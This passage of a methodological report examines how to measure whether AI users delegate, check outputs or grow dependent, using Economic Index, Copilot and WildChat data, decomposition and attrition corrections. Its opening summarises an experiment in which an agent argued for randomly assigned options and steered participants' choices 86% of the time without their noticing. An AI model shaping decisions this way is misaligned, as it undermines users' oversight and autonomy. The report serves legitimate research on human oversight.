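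The analysis included four choices between two reasonable options, such as which measure of productivity to use. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent then made an honest case for that option, but was instructed to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if it had no influence. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, which could be due to chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but an effect as large as the one on the four choices is unlikely to depend on details of the plan.

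Neither option was wrong, so following the agent was not overreliance in the usual sense. For a busy analyst, taking a reasonable suggestion may even be sensible. But hardly any participants seemed to notice the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

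This makes labels such as "the user set the direction" harder to trust. A specialist who discussed each option and then confirmed a choice would appear to be in charge, even if the agent's preference had largely determined that choice. Asking the specialist afterwards would not necessarily reveal the agent's influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues could measure it only because they assigned the agent's preferences at random.

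### More output than people can read

Reading all of the AI's output is becoming impractical for people who run several agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour employees worked.

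This figure estimates how long full reading would take, based on the average amount of text an agent produces per session (Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). It doesn't measure how much people read. Anthropic's staff also use AI far more than most people do. Still, if good oversight meant reading every line, these employees would either be overseeing their agents poorly or spending most of their time reading.

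Users who don't read all of an AI's output could supervise it in other ways. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees were building tools to show what their agents were doing. Someone who reads only the results of automated tests may catch more failures than someone who skims every page. Supervision should be judged by whether serious mistakes get through, and the number of lines a person has read is a poor guide to that.

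The time an agent spends waiting is also hard to interpret. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic happen because the agent is waiting for a person. During a 20-minute wait, that person may be studying the output closely or sitting in a meeting.

### What would tell the readings apart

For each signal, an analyst needs some further observation before drawing a conclusion about whether the user checks the AI's work.

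| Signal in the log | Innocent reading | Worrying reading | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts nearly every answer | Nearly every answer was right | User accepts the wrong ones too | Share of known or planted errors that the user rejects |
| Conversation ends when the draft appears | User checks and edits it in another program | User sends it unread | The version the user sent, compared with the AI's draft |
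| User asks follow-up questions | User tests the answer against other knowledge | User has doubts but lets the AI talk them round | Whether the user consulted another source, and whether the error is in the final work |
| User asks for changes | User is correcting mistakes | User changes the style and misses the mistakes | What the changes concerned, and which errors remain |
| User never questions finished code or documents | User runs the code, or a colleague reviews the document | User assumes that polished work is correct | Test results, review comments and later corrections |
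| User delegates a consequential task | A competent person reviews the result | Nobody reviews it | A record of who reviewed it and what they caught |
| User approves agent actions automatically | User watches the work, or tests catch failures | User has stopped paying attention | Whether the user chose the setting, and how many failures someone catches |
| User often interrupts the agent | User notices problems early | User gives poor instructions, or is merely impatient | The reason for each interruption, and the problems the user missed |
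| Agent waits a long time for a reply | User is reading the output | User is busy with something else | Scrolling and other activity on the screen during the wait |
| User confirms each choice the agent proposes | User has weighed the options | User adopts whatever the agent prefers | Whether choices change when the agent's preference is assigned at random |

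## Separating changes in tasks and models from changes in habits

The share of conversations in which users delegate the work to an AI can rise even while they delegate less in every kind of task, if their conversations shift toward tasks they delegate more often. A rise in the overall share therefore doesn't show by itself that users have become more inclined to delegate.

Suppose that people use an assistant only for coursework and coding, in equal amounts. They delegate the whole task in 30% of coursework conversations and 60% of coding conversations, so the overall rate is 45%. A year later, coding makes up 70% of use, and people delegate slightly less of both:

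| | Share of use, year 1 | Delegated, year 1 | Share of use, year 2 | Delegated, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework | 50% | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| Coding | 50% | 60% | 70% | 58% |
| Overall | 100% | 45% | 100% | 49% |

The overall rate rises by 4 points because people now do more of the work that they were always more likely to delegate.

### Splitting the change in two

The *Kitagawa decomposition*, named after the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, divides such a change into a part due to task mix and a part due to different behaviour within each task:

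> task-mix effect = sum over tasks of (change in share × average delegation rate)
>
> habit effect = sum over tasks of (change in delegation rate × average share)

Over the two years, coursework has an average delegation rate of 29% and an average share of 40%. For coding, the averages are 59% and 60%.

> task-mix effect = (−20 points × 29%) + (20 points × 59%) = +6 points
>
> habit effect = (−2 points × 40%) + (−2 points × 60%) = −2 points

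Together these give the observed rise of 4 points. Applying the second year's delegation rates to the first year's task mix is a simpler way to make the same comparison, and it gives 43%, down from 45%.

Some analysts use the first year's values instead of averages. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses this method to test whether job adverts changed because firms were hiring for different jobs or because the jobs themselves had changed. The method adds a third term, the *interaction*, for the effect of shares and rates changing together. In the example it is zero because both delegation rates fell equally. If coursework had stayed at 30% and coding had fallen to 56%, task mix would add 6 points, habits would subtract 2, and the interaction would subtract another 0.8. Using averages would give +5.6 for task mix and −2.4 for habits. The total is the same, but readers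 need to know which method was used to interpret the separate terms.

The "habit effect" combines changes in habit with everything else that changes delegation within a task, such as a better model, easier assignments or different users.

### Task mix in the Anthropic Economic Index

The Economic Index combines its five interaction types into two groups:

| Type | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
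| Directive | Hands over a complete task, with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through a task jointly with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for comments on their own work | Augmentation |

Automation in this sense differs from how much Claude decides. A request to translate a paragraph into French, for example, is highly automated but leaves Claude few decisions to make (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic therefore rates Claude's autonomy separately, on a scale from 1 to 5. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*, augmentation rose from 52% to 53% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, which could be read as less delegation. Average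 autonomy rose from 3.38 to 3.41 over the same period, which could be read as more. Both changes are very small.

The task mix changed much more over those three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Work hardly changed, from 46% to 45%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

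A shift of 7 points from coursework to personal use could easily hide a change in habits. If augmentation is 14 points less common in personal conversations than in coursework, the shift alone would lower the overall augmentation share by about 1 point (7% of 14). Augmentation within tasks would then have had to rise by about 2 points to produce the observed overall rise of about 1 point. If augmentation is instead 14 points more common in personal conversations, the shift explains the whole rise.

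School holidays account for some of the fall in coursework. The samples covered 13–20 November and 5–12 February, and many students were on break during the February period. Coursework fell by 12 points in countries where most students were on break, but it also fell by 5 points where term was in progress. New users probably contributed too, since Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements brought in many people who had never used Claude.

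Coding was also moving from Claude.ai to other products, particularly Claude Code. This can make delegation seem to fall when it hasn't. A programmer might bring 20 jobs a week to Claude.ai, handing over 10 and discussing the other 10. If she then starts using Claude Code for 8 of the 10 jobs she hands over, the delegation rate in her remaining chats drops from 50% to 17%, although she still delegates half of her work.

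Combining data from the two products creates other problems. Anthropic counts Claude Code as API traffic, meaning requests that reach Claude through other software. Each API record is a single request and reply with no link to earlier ones, so an analyst can't see the back-and-forth that would mark a longer session as collaborative. Claude Code also splits a coding job into many small requests, each counted as a separate task, so the programmer's 8 jobs might become 200 records.

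### New classifiers and new products

Changes in how a company measures delegation can also look like changes in habits. For the August 2025 data, Anthropic labelled conversations with a newer model than before. When it relabelled the same data with the older model, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%. Directive use still rose significantly with the older model, so the switch to a newer model doesn't explain the whole rise, but the size of the rise depended on which model did the labelling.

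Anthropic changed the classifier model again for the November data, in which automation fell from 49% to 45%. It says the choice of model usually has a modest effect, but this four-point fall is the same size as the difference between the two models on the August data. That doesn't show that the new classifier caused the fall, but ruling it out would require labeling one month's conversations with both the old and new models.

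New categories can cause the same problem. Coding and related tasks made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations in November and 35% in February, but the February figure uses a newer version of the US government's occupation codes. Anthropic's own comparison shows the share falling by 18% since August.

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling, combined ordinary chats with those in its Cowork product, and introduced a classifier for what each conversation produced. Continuous sampling showed how much the choice of days matters. Personal use rose from about 35% on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends, and on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The November and February samples both ran from a Thursday to the next Thursday, so weekends shouldn't distort a comparison between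 them, but a Monday-to-Friday sample would be a poor match for either.

The June report's new output classifier labeled 93% of conversations as producing an "artifact". The January figure in the *AI Fluency Index* was 12.3%. The June share is higher because the report also counts explanations and advice given in the chat, not because users started producing seven times as many documents in a few months.

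When a company adds a product to its data, average delegation can change even if nobody changes how they use either product, because people delegate differently in each. In the June data, Claude's autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of this gap to people delegating more when producing the same kind of output, and the rest to a different mix of outputs. Claude Code also uses Anthropic's most capable models more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that used Sonnet, the mid-range model. People may choose Claude Code for jobs they already planned to hand over, so the gap doesn't show that Claude Code makes them delegate more.

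These shifts can affect conclusions beyond the original reports. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) examined how researchers use Claude conversations to estimate AI's effect on employment. When they kept the method fixed but replaced the earliest consumer data with the latest, the estimated fall in employment associated with greater exposure to AI grew from 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points. They point out that product launches, price changes and business contracts alter who uses Claude, so collecting more conversations from the same platform doesn't solve the problem.

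The best protection against a break in the data is to label some conversations with both the old classifier and the new one. A company has to do this before it deletes the conversations, because afterwards nobody can find out how the new classifier would have labelled them. Sharma and colleagues could not use ordinary Claude.ai conversations to study a whole year because Anthropic keeps them for only a limited time.

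### Better models make more delegation sensible

Even with the same tasks, classifier and product, a rising delegation rate may be good news. As a model makes fewer errors, checking its work becomes less worthwhile. If a check would catch any error, it is worth doing when:

> error rate × cost of a missed error > cost of checking

Suppose that checking a spreadsheet formula takes 5 minutes and fixing a missed error takes an hour. If the AI gets 20% of formulas wrong, a user who skips the check loses an average of 12 minutes per formula, so the user should check. If a later model gets only 2% wrong, the average loss falls to 1.2 minutes, and checking every formula wastes time.

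A user who never checks has an overreliance rate of 100% in both years, even though not checking is a bad strategy in the first year and a good one in the second. The right strategy also depends on how long a missed error takes to fix. If it took ten hours, an error rate of 2% would again lose the user 12 minutes on average, and the user should go back to checking.

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) also argues that handing over the same work can mean different things depending on time pressure, the stakes and how competent the user thinks the AI is. It proposes recording these factors alongside each handover. Users may misjudge the AI's competence, however. Someone who stops checking its work after reading an enthusiastic advertisement could delegate as often as someone who has compared a hundred of its answers with the correct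 ones.

Better models also change the transcripts directly. If a model gets 40% of first answers wrong, a user who asks for a correction every time will end 60% of conversations after one exchange. With a new model that gets 20% wrong, that rises to 80%. More conversations now look directive, although the user is just as careful as before. The Kitagawa decomposition would count the whole increase as a habit effect.

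This may partly explain why directive use rose between around the start of 2025 and August 2025. During that period, creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of Claude.ai use, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. More reliable models may have left users with fewer mistakes to fix, but Anthropic's data can't separate this effect from users' growing confidence.

One way to separate the effect of a new model from a change in habits is to compare people using different models in the same month. However, people often choose a model to suit the task. In February 2026, Claude.ai's paying users chose the most capable model for 55% of coding and related tasks but 45% of educational ones. If people delegate less in conversations with that model, it may be because they give it harder problems.

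A new model's release offers a better chance to separate the model's effect from changes in habits, especially if the company switches everyone to it on the same day. If existing users suddenly delegate more of the same tasks within days, the new model is a more likely cause than a gradual change in habits. The February sample was badly timed for this comparison because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 around the same time, and a one-week sample leaves little room to compare use before and after the release.

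### A rising trend in rated conversations

The longest series on users' vulnerability to AI influence comes from Sharma and colleagues. They analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps these for longer than others. Because they sampled from each month and applied the same classifiers and instructions throughout, their series avoids the breaks in the Economic Index.

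Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Conditions that may make disempowerment more likely, including reliance on the AI and especially vulnerability, also became more common. All the rates stayed below 10%. Signs that disempowerment had actually happened also increased in the summer, but became rarer towards the end of the period.

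Task mix explains some of this. The six subject areas with the highest rates of disempowerment potential all became more popular. But the rates also rose within those areas, so a change in subjects can't be the whole explanation. Sharma and colleagues consider several others:

| Possible explanation | Evidence for or against it |
|---|---|
| Users' lives became more difficult | Sharma and colleagues think this unlikely, as they see no reason for vulnerability in the population to follow a clear trend |
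| Users became more willing to disclose problems | Would fit the especially large rise in vulnerability, and could come from growing familiarity with Claude |
| Different people began rating conversations | Would fit the rise within subject areas, because who leaves ratings can change there too |
| Users had fewer ordinary failures to complain about | Would raise the share of worrying conversations even if their number stayed the same |
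| New models behaved differently | The rise coincided with the releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but took place over several months and not all at once |

A drop in complaints can raise the share of rated conversations that have disempowerment potential, even if those conversations become no more common or severe. Suppose that 1,000 rated conversations include 50 with disempowerment potential and 500 in which users gave a thumbs down because Claude failed at a simple task. A better model halves the number of these failures, and the users who would have complained about the other half leave no rating. The same 50 conversations are now among 750, so their share rises from 5% to 6.7%.

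The same thing could happen within a subject area. People asking for relationship advice also complain about answers that are too long or ignore half the question. So the rise within high-risk areas is good evidence against a simple change in subjects, but it is little evidence of whether the people leaving ratings, or their reasons for doing so, changed.

Anthropic could test whether the mix of people leaving ratings changed by calculating the share of all conversations that received a rating each month, broken down by subject and by thumbs up or down. If those shares stayed steady, such a change would be less likely, but one group of raters could still have replaced another of the same size.

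Changes in users' willingness to disclose are harder to test. Someone who wrote "help me answer this message" in 2024 might write "I'm panicking, help me answer this message" in 2025, but may have been just as upset the first time. Because the scale for reliance counts only what users state openly, measured reliance would rise if users became more candid, even if they needed Claude no more than before.

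Candour could also be part of a real change, because users who confide more in Claude may then begin to rely on it more. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may feel more comfortable being vulnerable with Claude or asking it for advice as they spend more time with it. They think several of these causes probably acted together. The trend is a good reason to draw random samples of ordinary conversations regularly and label them in the same way, but it is not enough to show that Claude's users as a whole became more dependent during 2025.

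### What adjustment can't fix

Adjusting for task mix works only if the categories separate tasks that people delegate at different rates. Suppose coding consists of short scripts, which people delegate 80% of the time, and system design, which they delegate 40% of the time. If scripts go from half of coding to three quarters, the delegation rate for coding rises from 60% to 70%. An analyst who classifies these conversations only as coding will attribute all 10 points to habits.

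Anthropic found that the rise in directive use appeared across a wide range of occupational groups, which makes a shift between those groups an unlikely explanation. But a shift between tasks within a group could still explain some of the rise. Writing new code and debugging, for example, belong to the same group, and their shares changed considerably over that period.

Finer task categories help, but each contains fewer conversations. Anthropic found over 3,000 different work tasks in a sample of 1 million conversations, and the ten most common accounted for 24% of the total. Many of the others had too few conversations to give a reliable rate, and Anthropic leaves out the rarest to protect privacy. Anthropic can compare new and long-standing users within narrowly defined tasks because it has access to the individual records, while outside researchers mostly have only the published totals.

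Even a narrow category can contain tasks of very different difficulty. Anthropic notes that "debugging" may mean fixing a small error in one function or reworking an entire codebase. To gauge difficulty, it has Claude estimate how long a person would need without AI and how many years of education it takes to understand the request. Between November and February, the estimated time fell by about 2 minutes and the education level fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, so tasks may have become slightly easier. Anthropic considers these estimates reliable for the direction of a change but not for exact values. They also don't measure how serious a mistake would be, and one in a short email to a landlord may matter more than one in a long story written for fun.

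Yin and Ogut face a related limit when they adjust Claude data to match the US workforce. They can give less weight to programmers, who are heavily overrepresented, and more to restaurant staff. But they can't correct for which parts of their jobs people bring to Claude, because no representative survey records how long workers spend using AI on each task. If accountants ask Claude only unusual tax questions, weighting accountants correctly still won't show how they handle routine bookkeeping.

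A more basic problem arises when dependence itself changes the tasks people bring. Suppose a man uses an assistant for difficult reports and simple emails, and delegates 20% of the reports and 80% of the emails. At first, reports make up 80% of his use, so his overall delegation rate is 32%. Then he loses confidence in his writing and starts asking for help with messages he used to write himself. Emails grow to 60% of his use, and his overall rate rises to 56%, although his rate for each task stays the same.

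His delegation rates for reports and emails haven't changed, so the Kitagawa decomposition attributes the entire 24-point increase to task mix. But he now asks for help with simple emails, which is the change a study of dependence should detect. An analyst who adjusts for task mix would remove that change along with the confound and report that the user's habits are stable.

Leaving out the adjustment can also mislead, because a new job that involved more email could have caused the same rise in his use. The analyst therefore needs to know why the mix of tasks changed. School holidays, new products and classifier changes don't result from a person's dependence, so it makes sense to adjust for them. When people start bringing simpler tasks for no obvious outside reason, the analyst should report that shift separately and find out whether they can still do those tasks alone.

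## Accounting for users who leave, stay or arrive

Even after an analyst adjusts for task mix, average delegation can rise without any user changing their habits, because users who delegate less may leave sooner than those who delegate more.

Suppose that 1,000 people sign up in the same week. Of these, 200 are "delegators", who hand over the whole task in 80% of their conversations. The other 800 are "collaborators", who do so in 30%. After six months, most of the delegators are still active, but fewer than half of the collaborators are:

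| | Delegation rate | Active at the start | Active after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegators | 80% | 200 | 160 |
| Collaborators | 30% | 800 | 320 |
| All users | | 1,000 | 480 |
| Average delegation rate | | 40% | 47% |

Average delegation in this cohort would rise by 7 points in half a year, even though no user's behavior changed. If the two groups' retention rates were swapped, the average would fall to 36%, and the same users would appear to be growing more independent.

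### Counting people or counting conversations

The averages above count each person once. Most transcript studies instead draw a random sample of conversations, so someone with 50 conversations has 50 times as many chances to appear as someone with one. If each delegator has five times as many conversations as each collaborator, the 20% of new users who are delegators account for 56% of new users' conversations. Measured by conversation, delegation starts at 58% and rises to 66%.

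Both sets of figures are correct, but they measure different things. The share of conversations shows how much of the assistant's work consists of whole tasks. To support a claim about people, such as "the average user hands over more work than before", analysts need the average across users. They can calculate it by choosing users at random and taking the same number of conversations from each, or by dividing each conversation's weight by the number of conversations its user had. Either way, they need to know which conversations belong to the same account.

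Without that information, they can also mistake heavier use for turnover among users. If all 1,000 people stayed but the delegators doubled their number of conversations, the delegation rate per conversation would again rise from 58% to 66%. The doubling might be worth investigating as a possible sign of dependence, but it would not mean that anyone had become more inclined to delegate in a given conversation.

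### Following the same people on Bing Copilot

To test whether individuals change, Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot using 2024 data. They excluded anyone with a conversation between January and March, so that the remaining users were probably new, and tracked those users from April to September. Because a simple random sample would have contained few frequent users, they chose about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more who were active on at least 50 days. For comparison, they also sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day to track the service as a whole.

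The service changed considerably in those six months:

| What users wanted | Share in the first ten days | Share in the last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| To look up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| To gather information for a task | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| To have text written or edited | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| To reach a particular website | 5.3% | 1.7% |

These figures alone can't show whether people were learning to use Copilot for harder work or letting it do more of their writing. To find out, Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. Individuals had changed very little. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, judged by sentence length, and their rate of completed tasks rose by 0–2%. The corresponding changes across the service were about three times as large. Some even went in the opposite direction. For example, the number of messages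 per conversation rose across the service but fell among moderately active individuals.

Most of the change came from new arrivals. Many people used Copilot on only a few days, and among those active on one to four days, later joiners already behaved differently from earlier ones. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. Even in their early conversations, heavy users made more complex requests and brought more professional work, so they were mostly not light users who had gradually learned to do more.

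Individual users did change in one respect, bringing about 10–30% fewer different purposes and subjects to Copilot in the last quarter of their use than in the first. Hicke and Tomlinson describe this as a move from exploring what the assistant can do to exploiting what works.

This is the best evidence in the transcript literature that a trend across a service can come from a change in who uses it rather than changes in individual users. But it doesn't show that dependence never develops. The study didn't measure delegation or checking, and its averages could hide people who changed in opposite directions, as Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge. If 5% of users came to rely on Copilot far more and another 5% far less, the average might not change. Dependence probably affects a minority, so an average is a poor way to look for it. The individual histories also leave out anyone active on fewer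 than four days, and none covers more than six months.

New users can also change the data suddenly. *State of AI* (2026) analysed traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, and found that programming often made up more than 80% of the text that xAI's models handled there. In late November 2025, the shares of technology, role play and academic work rose. At about that time, some consumer apps began offering xAI's model for free, which probably brought in many people who were not developers.

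### Who is in the public data

Outside researchers can rarely obtain histories like those from Copilot, so many of them use WildChat. Its creators offered free access to GPT models through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and in return users agreed to share their conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat and found that its users were far from typical. The table compares people active on no more than ten days in each dataset:

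| Subject | Share of Copilot conversations | Share of WildChat conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |

Even light users of WildChat often used it for programming and creative writing. WildChat conversations were closer in purpose and subject to those of Copilot's most active users than to those of its least active. A researcher who treats WildChat as a sample of ordinary users will therefore over-represent *power users* (frequent, skilled users).

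Across the full dataset, 39% of conversations began with a long block of text shared by at least 99 other conversations, which suggests that some "users" may have been sending prompts in bulk rather than chatting. One such template, which asked for prompts for an image generator, accounted for more than 145,000 conversations. Most of the bulk use came after August 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson left out the later data.

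WildChat also identifies users only by their scrambled internet address, so one person can appear as several users after changing networks, and a household can appear as one user. Light and moderate users seemed to use the chatbot for more subjects and purposes over time, the opposite of the Copilot result. The difference could be real, or it could come from WildChat's unusual users or its unreliable way of linking their conversations.

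### Whether experience makes users better

Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index presents the strongest case that individuals do change. It used a one-week sample from February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were more likely to work through a task with Claude, much less likely to hand over a whole task, and 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work.

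Their conversations were more successful too, according to Claude, which judged the outcome from the transcript. Anthropic tested whether other differences could explain this:

| Comparison | Advantage of longer-standing users, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | About 5 |
| Within the same narrowly defined tasks | About 3 |
| Also adjusting for model, type of use and country | About 4 |

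The second row compares only people who made the same kind of request, such as a financial analysis of a particular company. Longer-standing users' advantage shrinks but does not disappear, so choosing easier tasks can't explain all of it. Anthropic suggests that people may get better at getting what they want from Claude as they use it. If so, experience would make users both more successful and more involved in the work, which would reassure anyone worried about dependence.

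Anthropic also cautions that early adopters may have been more technical from the start, and that people who found Claude unhelpful may have left before the sample was taken. These departures alone could produce the whole advantage. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 55% of their conversations and the other half in 75%, and nobody improves. The average starts at 65%. If 30% of the first group and 70% of the second are still active after six months, the average among those who remain is 69%. Adjusting for task doesn't remove this effect if the two groups bring the same tasks and differ only in how well they explain them.

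The Copilot result makes this explanation more plausible, because the people who used Copilot most were already different in their earliest conversations, and individuals' completion rates barely rose. But it doesn't rule out that people learned by using Claude. The completion measure in the Copilot study mostly reflected whether the user had a concrete task, whereas Anthropic assessed whether the conversation succeeded. Some of Anthropic's users had also been using Claude for years, long enough to acquire skills that a six-month study would miss. Together, the studies suggest that much of the 4-point advantage was probably there from the start, but they can't show how much.

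Anthropic has used tenure, the number of months since someone signed up, to represent two different things. In March it treated tenure as a measure of experience. In its June report it used tenure as a proxy for enthusiasm, because tenure separates early adopters from later ones. It wanted to know whether enthusiasm explained why people who delegate more are also more optimistic about their jobs, and adjusting for tenure made little difference. Both uses are reasonable, but tenure alone can't distinguish the effects of experience from those of enthusiasm.

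A more direct test would compare each person's success rate in their first month with their rate in their seventh. Anthropic would need to label the conversations before deleting them and keep the labels. Even then, it could make this comparison only for people who stayed.

### How early habits settle

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied how soon people form habits and whether those habits predict who stays. They used 139,535 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. They split each session's opening message into what the user wanted and how the user asked for it. For example, in "Please write a Python program", "please" is part of the phrasing and the rest is the request. They converted both parts into embeddings to measure how much each user's messages varied.

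Users' phrasing settled within three to five sessions, after which the average regular user relied on about two to four ways of asking. But the same people kept bringing new kinds of request, about 13 in every 20 sessions. Their styles also did not converge, as they might have if everyone were gradually discovering the best way to write a prompt.

People tended to keep using words from their first five sessions. Those who had written "please" in one of those sessions used it in 29% of their later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues see this as evidence that early attempts shape later behaviour, and they tried to allow for some people simply being more polite. Their model can't fully separate these explanations because it still compares people who wrote "please" early on with people who didn't. Someone who says "please" to everyone would have used it in both early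 and later sessions.

People who varied their phrasing more at the start also stayed longer. Zhu and colleagues measured variety on a scale where 0 means identical phrasing and requests from two different users typically differ by about 0.16. Each additional 0.01 of variety in a user's first few sessions was associated with roughly 5–6% more days of use afterwards. They don't claim that variety caused the longer use. Someone with many different jobs to do might vary their phrasing more and also have more reasons to return.

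Some users who seemed to quit may not have. A user would appear to have left if their internet address changed, or if they liked the free chatbot enough to buy a ChatGPT subscription. Zhu and colleagues don't know why people stopped, and they suggest studying users who silently quit. Still, if the link with retention is real, the people who remain after a year already behaved differently in their first week, so comparing them with this month's newcomers would reveal little about how a year of use changes a person. The study also covers only phrasing, so it would not detect someone who asks in the same way for years while checking the answers less and less.

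### Why tenure, sign-up date and calendar date can't be fully separated

Differences in delegation can come from three kinds of time. Tenure matters if people change as they gain experience. Sign-up date matters if those who joined early differ from those who joined late. Calendar date matters if something changes for everyone at once, such as the quality of the model. Analysts would like to estimate all three effects, but any two of the dates determine the third:

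> calendar date = sign-up date + tenure

Suppose that a company measures delegation in three cohorts on two dates, and that nobody leaves:

| Signed up | Delegation in January 2026 | Delegation in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 38% | 42% |
| July 2025 | 34% | 38% |
| January 2026 | 30% | 34% |

One explanation is that people delegate 4 points more with every six months of experience, whenever they joined, which would alarm someone worried about dependence. Another is that experience has no effect, but each cohort was 4 points less inclined to delegate than the one before, and a better model raised everyone's delegation by 4 points between January and July. Both explanations fit every number in the table, as does a mixture in which experience accounts for 2 points and the other two effects are half as large.

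More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the problem is in the arithmetic. If an analyst writes the delegation rate as

> rate = constant + *a* × tenure + *b* × sign-up date + *c* × calendar date

then adding any number to *a* and *b* and subtracting it from *c* leaves every predicted rate unchanged.

A sample from a single week is even more limited because it can't separate tenure from sign-up date. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, everyone with twelve months' tenure had signed up in February 2025, so the effects of learning and early adoption would look the same. Following one cohort separates tenure from sign-up date but not from calendar date. OpenAI attributes the growing activity of ChatGPT cohorts both to better models, which is a calendar effect, and to people discovering new uses, which is a tenure effect. The growth alone can't show how much each contributed. If OpenAI's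 averages covered only people who were still active, they could also have risen because light users left.

This arithmetic problem affects only steady trends. An abrupt change can still be informative, such as when every cohort suddenly delegates more after a new model arrives. If people in every cohort change during their first few sessions and then stop changing, whatever the date, early experience is the more likely cause.

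In WildChat, Zhu and colleagues identified 246 people who used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4 when it became available. Their last requests to GPT-3.5 had become very similar to each other, but their first requests to GPT-4 were phrased quite differently. Habits that looked settled became more flexible again when the new model arrived. But these people chose to switch, so they may have been unusually willing to experiment.

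The analyst can separate steady trends only by adding an assumption from outside the data. For example, they might assume that people who joined in March are like those who joined in April, if no advertising campaign or new product came in between. Any difference between the two groups on a given day would then come from the extra month of use. The assumption is more believable for neighbouring months than for people who joined two years apart, but a month gives dependence less time to develop.

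### What it means when someone leaves

The end of a chat history doesn't by itself show that a person can manage without an assistant. Suppose three people use Claude every day to write emails in Spanish and then stop, so their chat histories end the same way. The first has learned enough Spanish to write the emails herself. The second has moved to ChatGPT and now asks it about every sentence. The third got tired of correcting mistakes and went back to a dictionary.

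Most services lose many of their users, so counting every departure as regained independence would make almost any assistant look harmless. Ignoring the users who left could bias the result in either direction. The remaining users will look more dependent than the original group if those who learned enough to stop have left, and less dependent if the most dependent users have moved to a rival with higher message limits.

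OpenRouter's data show how common such moves could be, because customers can switch models without leaving the service. According to *State of AI*, even in the most loyal groups, such as the people who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, only about 40% still used the model after five months. These figures measure loyalty to a model, and many of those who left probably still used AI. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly developers, who may switch more readily than other people.

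Some departures are temporary. In several groups of DeepSeek users, the share who were active fell and then rose again two or three months after they started. *State of AI* suggests that people tried alternatives and found that DeepSeek suited them better. That is a guess about their motives, and a lower price or a new project could also have brought them back. Whatever the reason, an analyst who counted them as lost after a month would have been wrong.

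### Correcting for users who leave

One remedy is a *fixed panel*, which compares the same people at both dates. In the opening example, the 480 people who stayed had an average delegation rate of 47% both when they joined and six months later, so the false increase disappears. The analyst should give each person equal weight, because the average per conversation could still rise if the delegators began to chat more.

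A panel shows how the users who stayed have changed. The result applies to everyone who signed up only if those who left would have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if people leave because their needs have changed. A panel also excludes later arrivals, so it becomes less like the current users over time. And because its members gain experience while the models improve, it can't separate the effects of the two.

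*Weighting for drop-out* tries to restore the original mix of people. Each person who stayed stands in for similar people who left, with a weight equal to one divided by the probability of staying:

> delegators: 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and 160 × 1.25 = 200 people
>
> collaborators: 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, and 320 × 2.5 = 800 people

The weighted average is 40%, the same as at the start. In practice, analysts have to estimate each person's probability of staying from information such as their early habits, their country and whether they pay. Weighting works only if everyone had some chance of staying. If every free-trial user left when the trial ended, nobody remains to represent them.

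Weighting also assumes that, among people who look alike in the data, those who left now behave like those who stayed. Suppose that the 480 collaborators who left moved to a rival assistant and now delegate in 60% of their conversations there, while everyone else kept their old habits. The true average across the 1,000 people would be 54%, but the weighted estimate would still be 40%, and the first company could not detect the error from its own data.

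*Best-case and worst-case bounds* avoid assumptions about those who left by calculating the result for every possibility. They need an outcome that applies to everyone, including people who have given up AI altogether. A delegation rate doesn't qualify, because someone with no conversations doesn't have one, but whether a person is dependent does. Suppose that a reliable test finds that 48 of the 480 remaining users are dependent:

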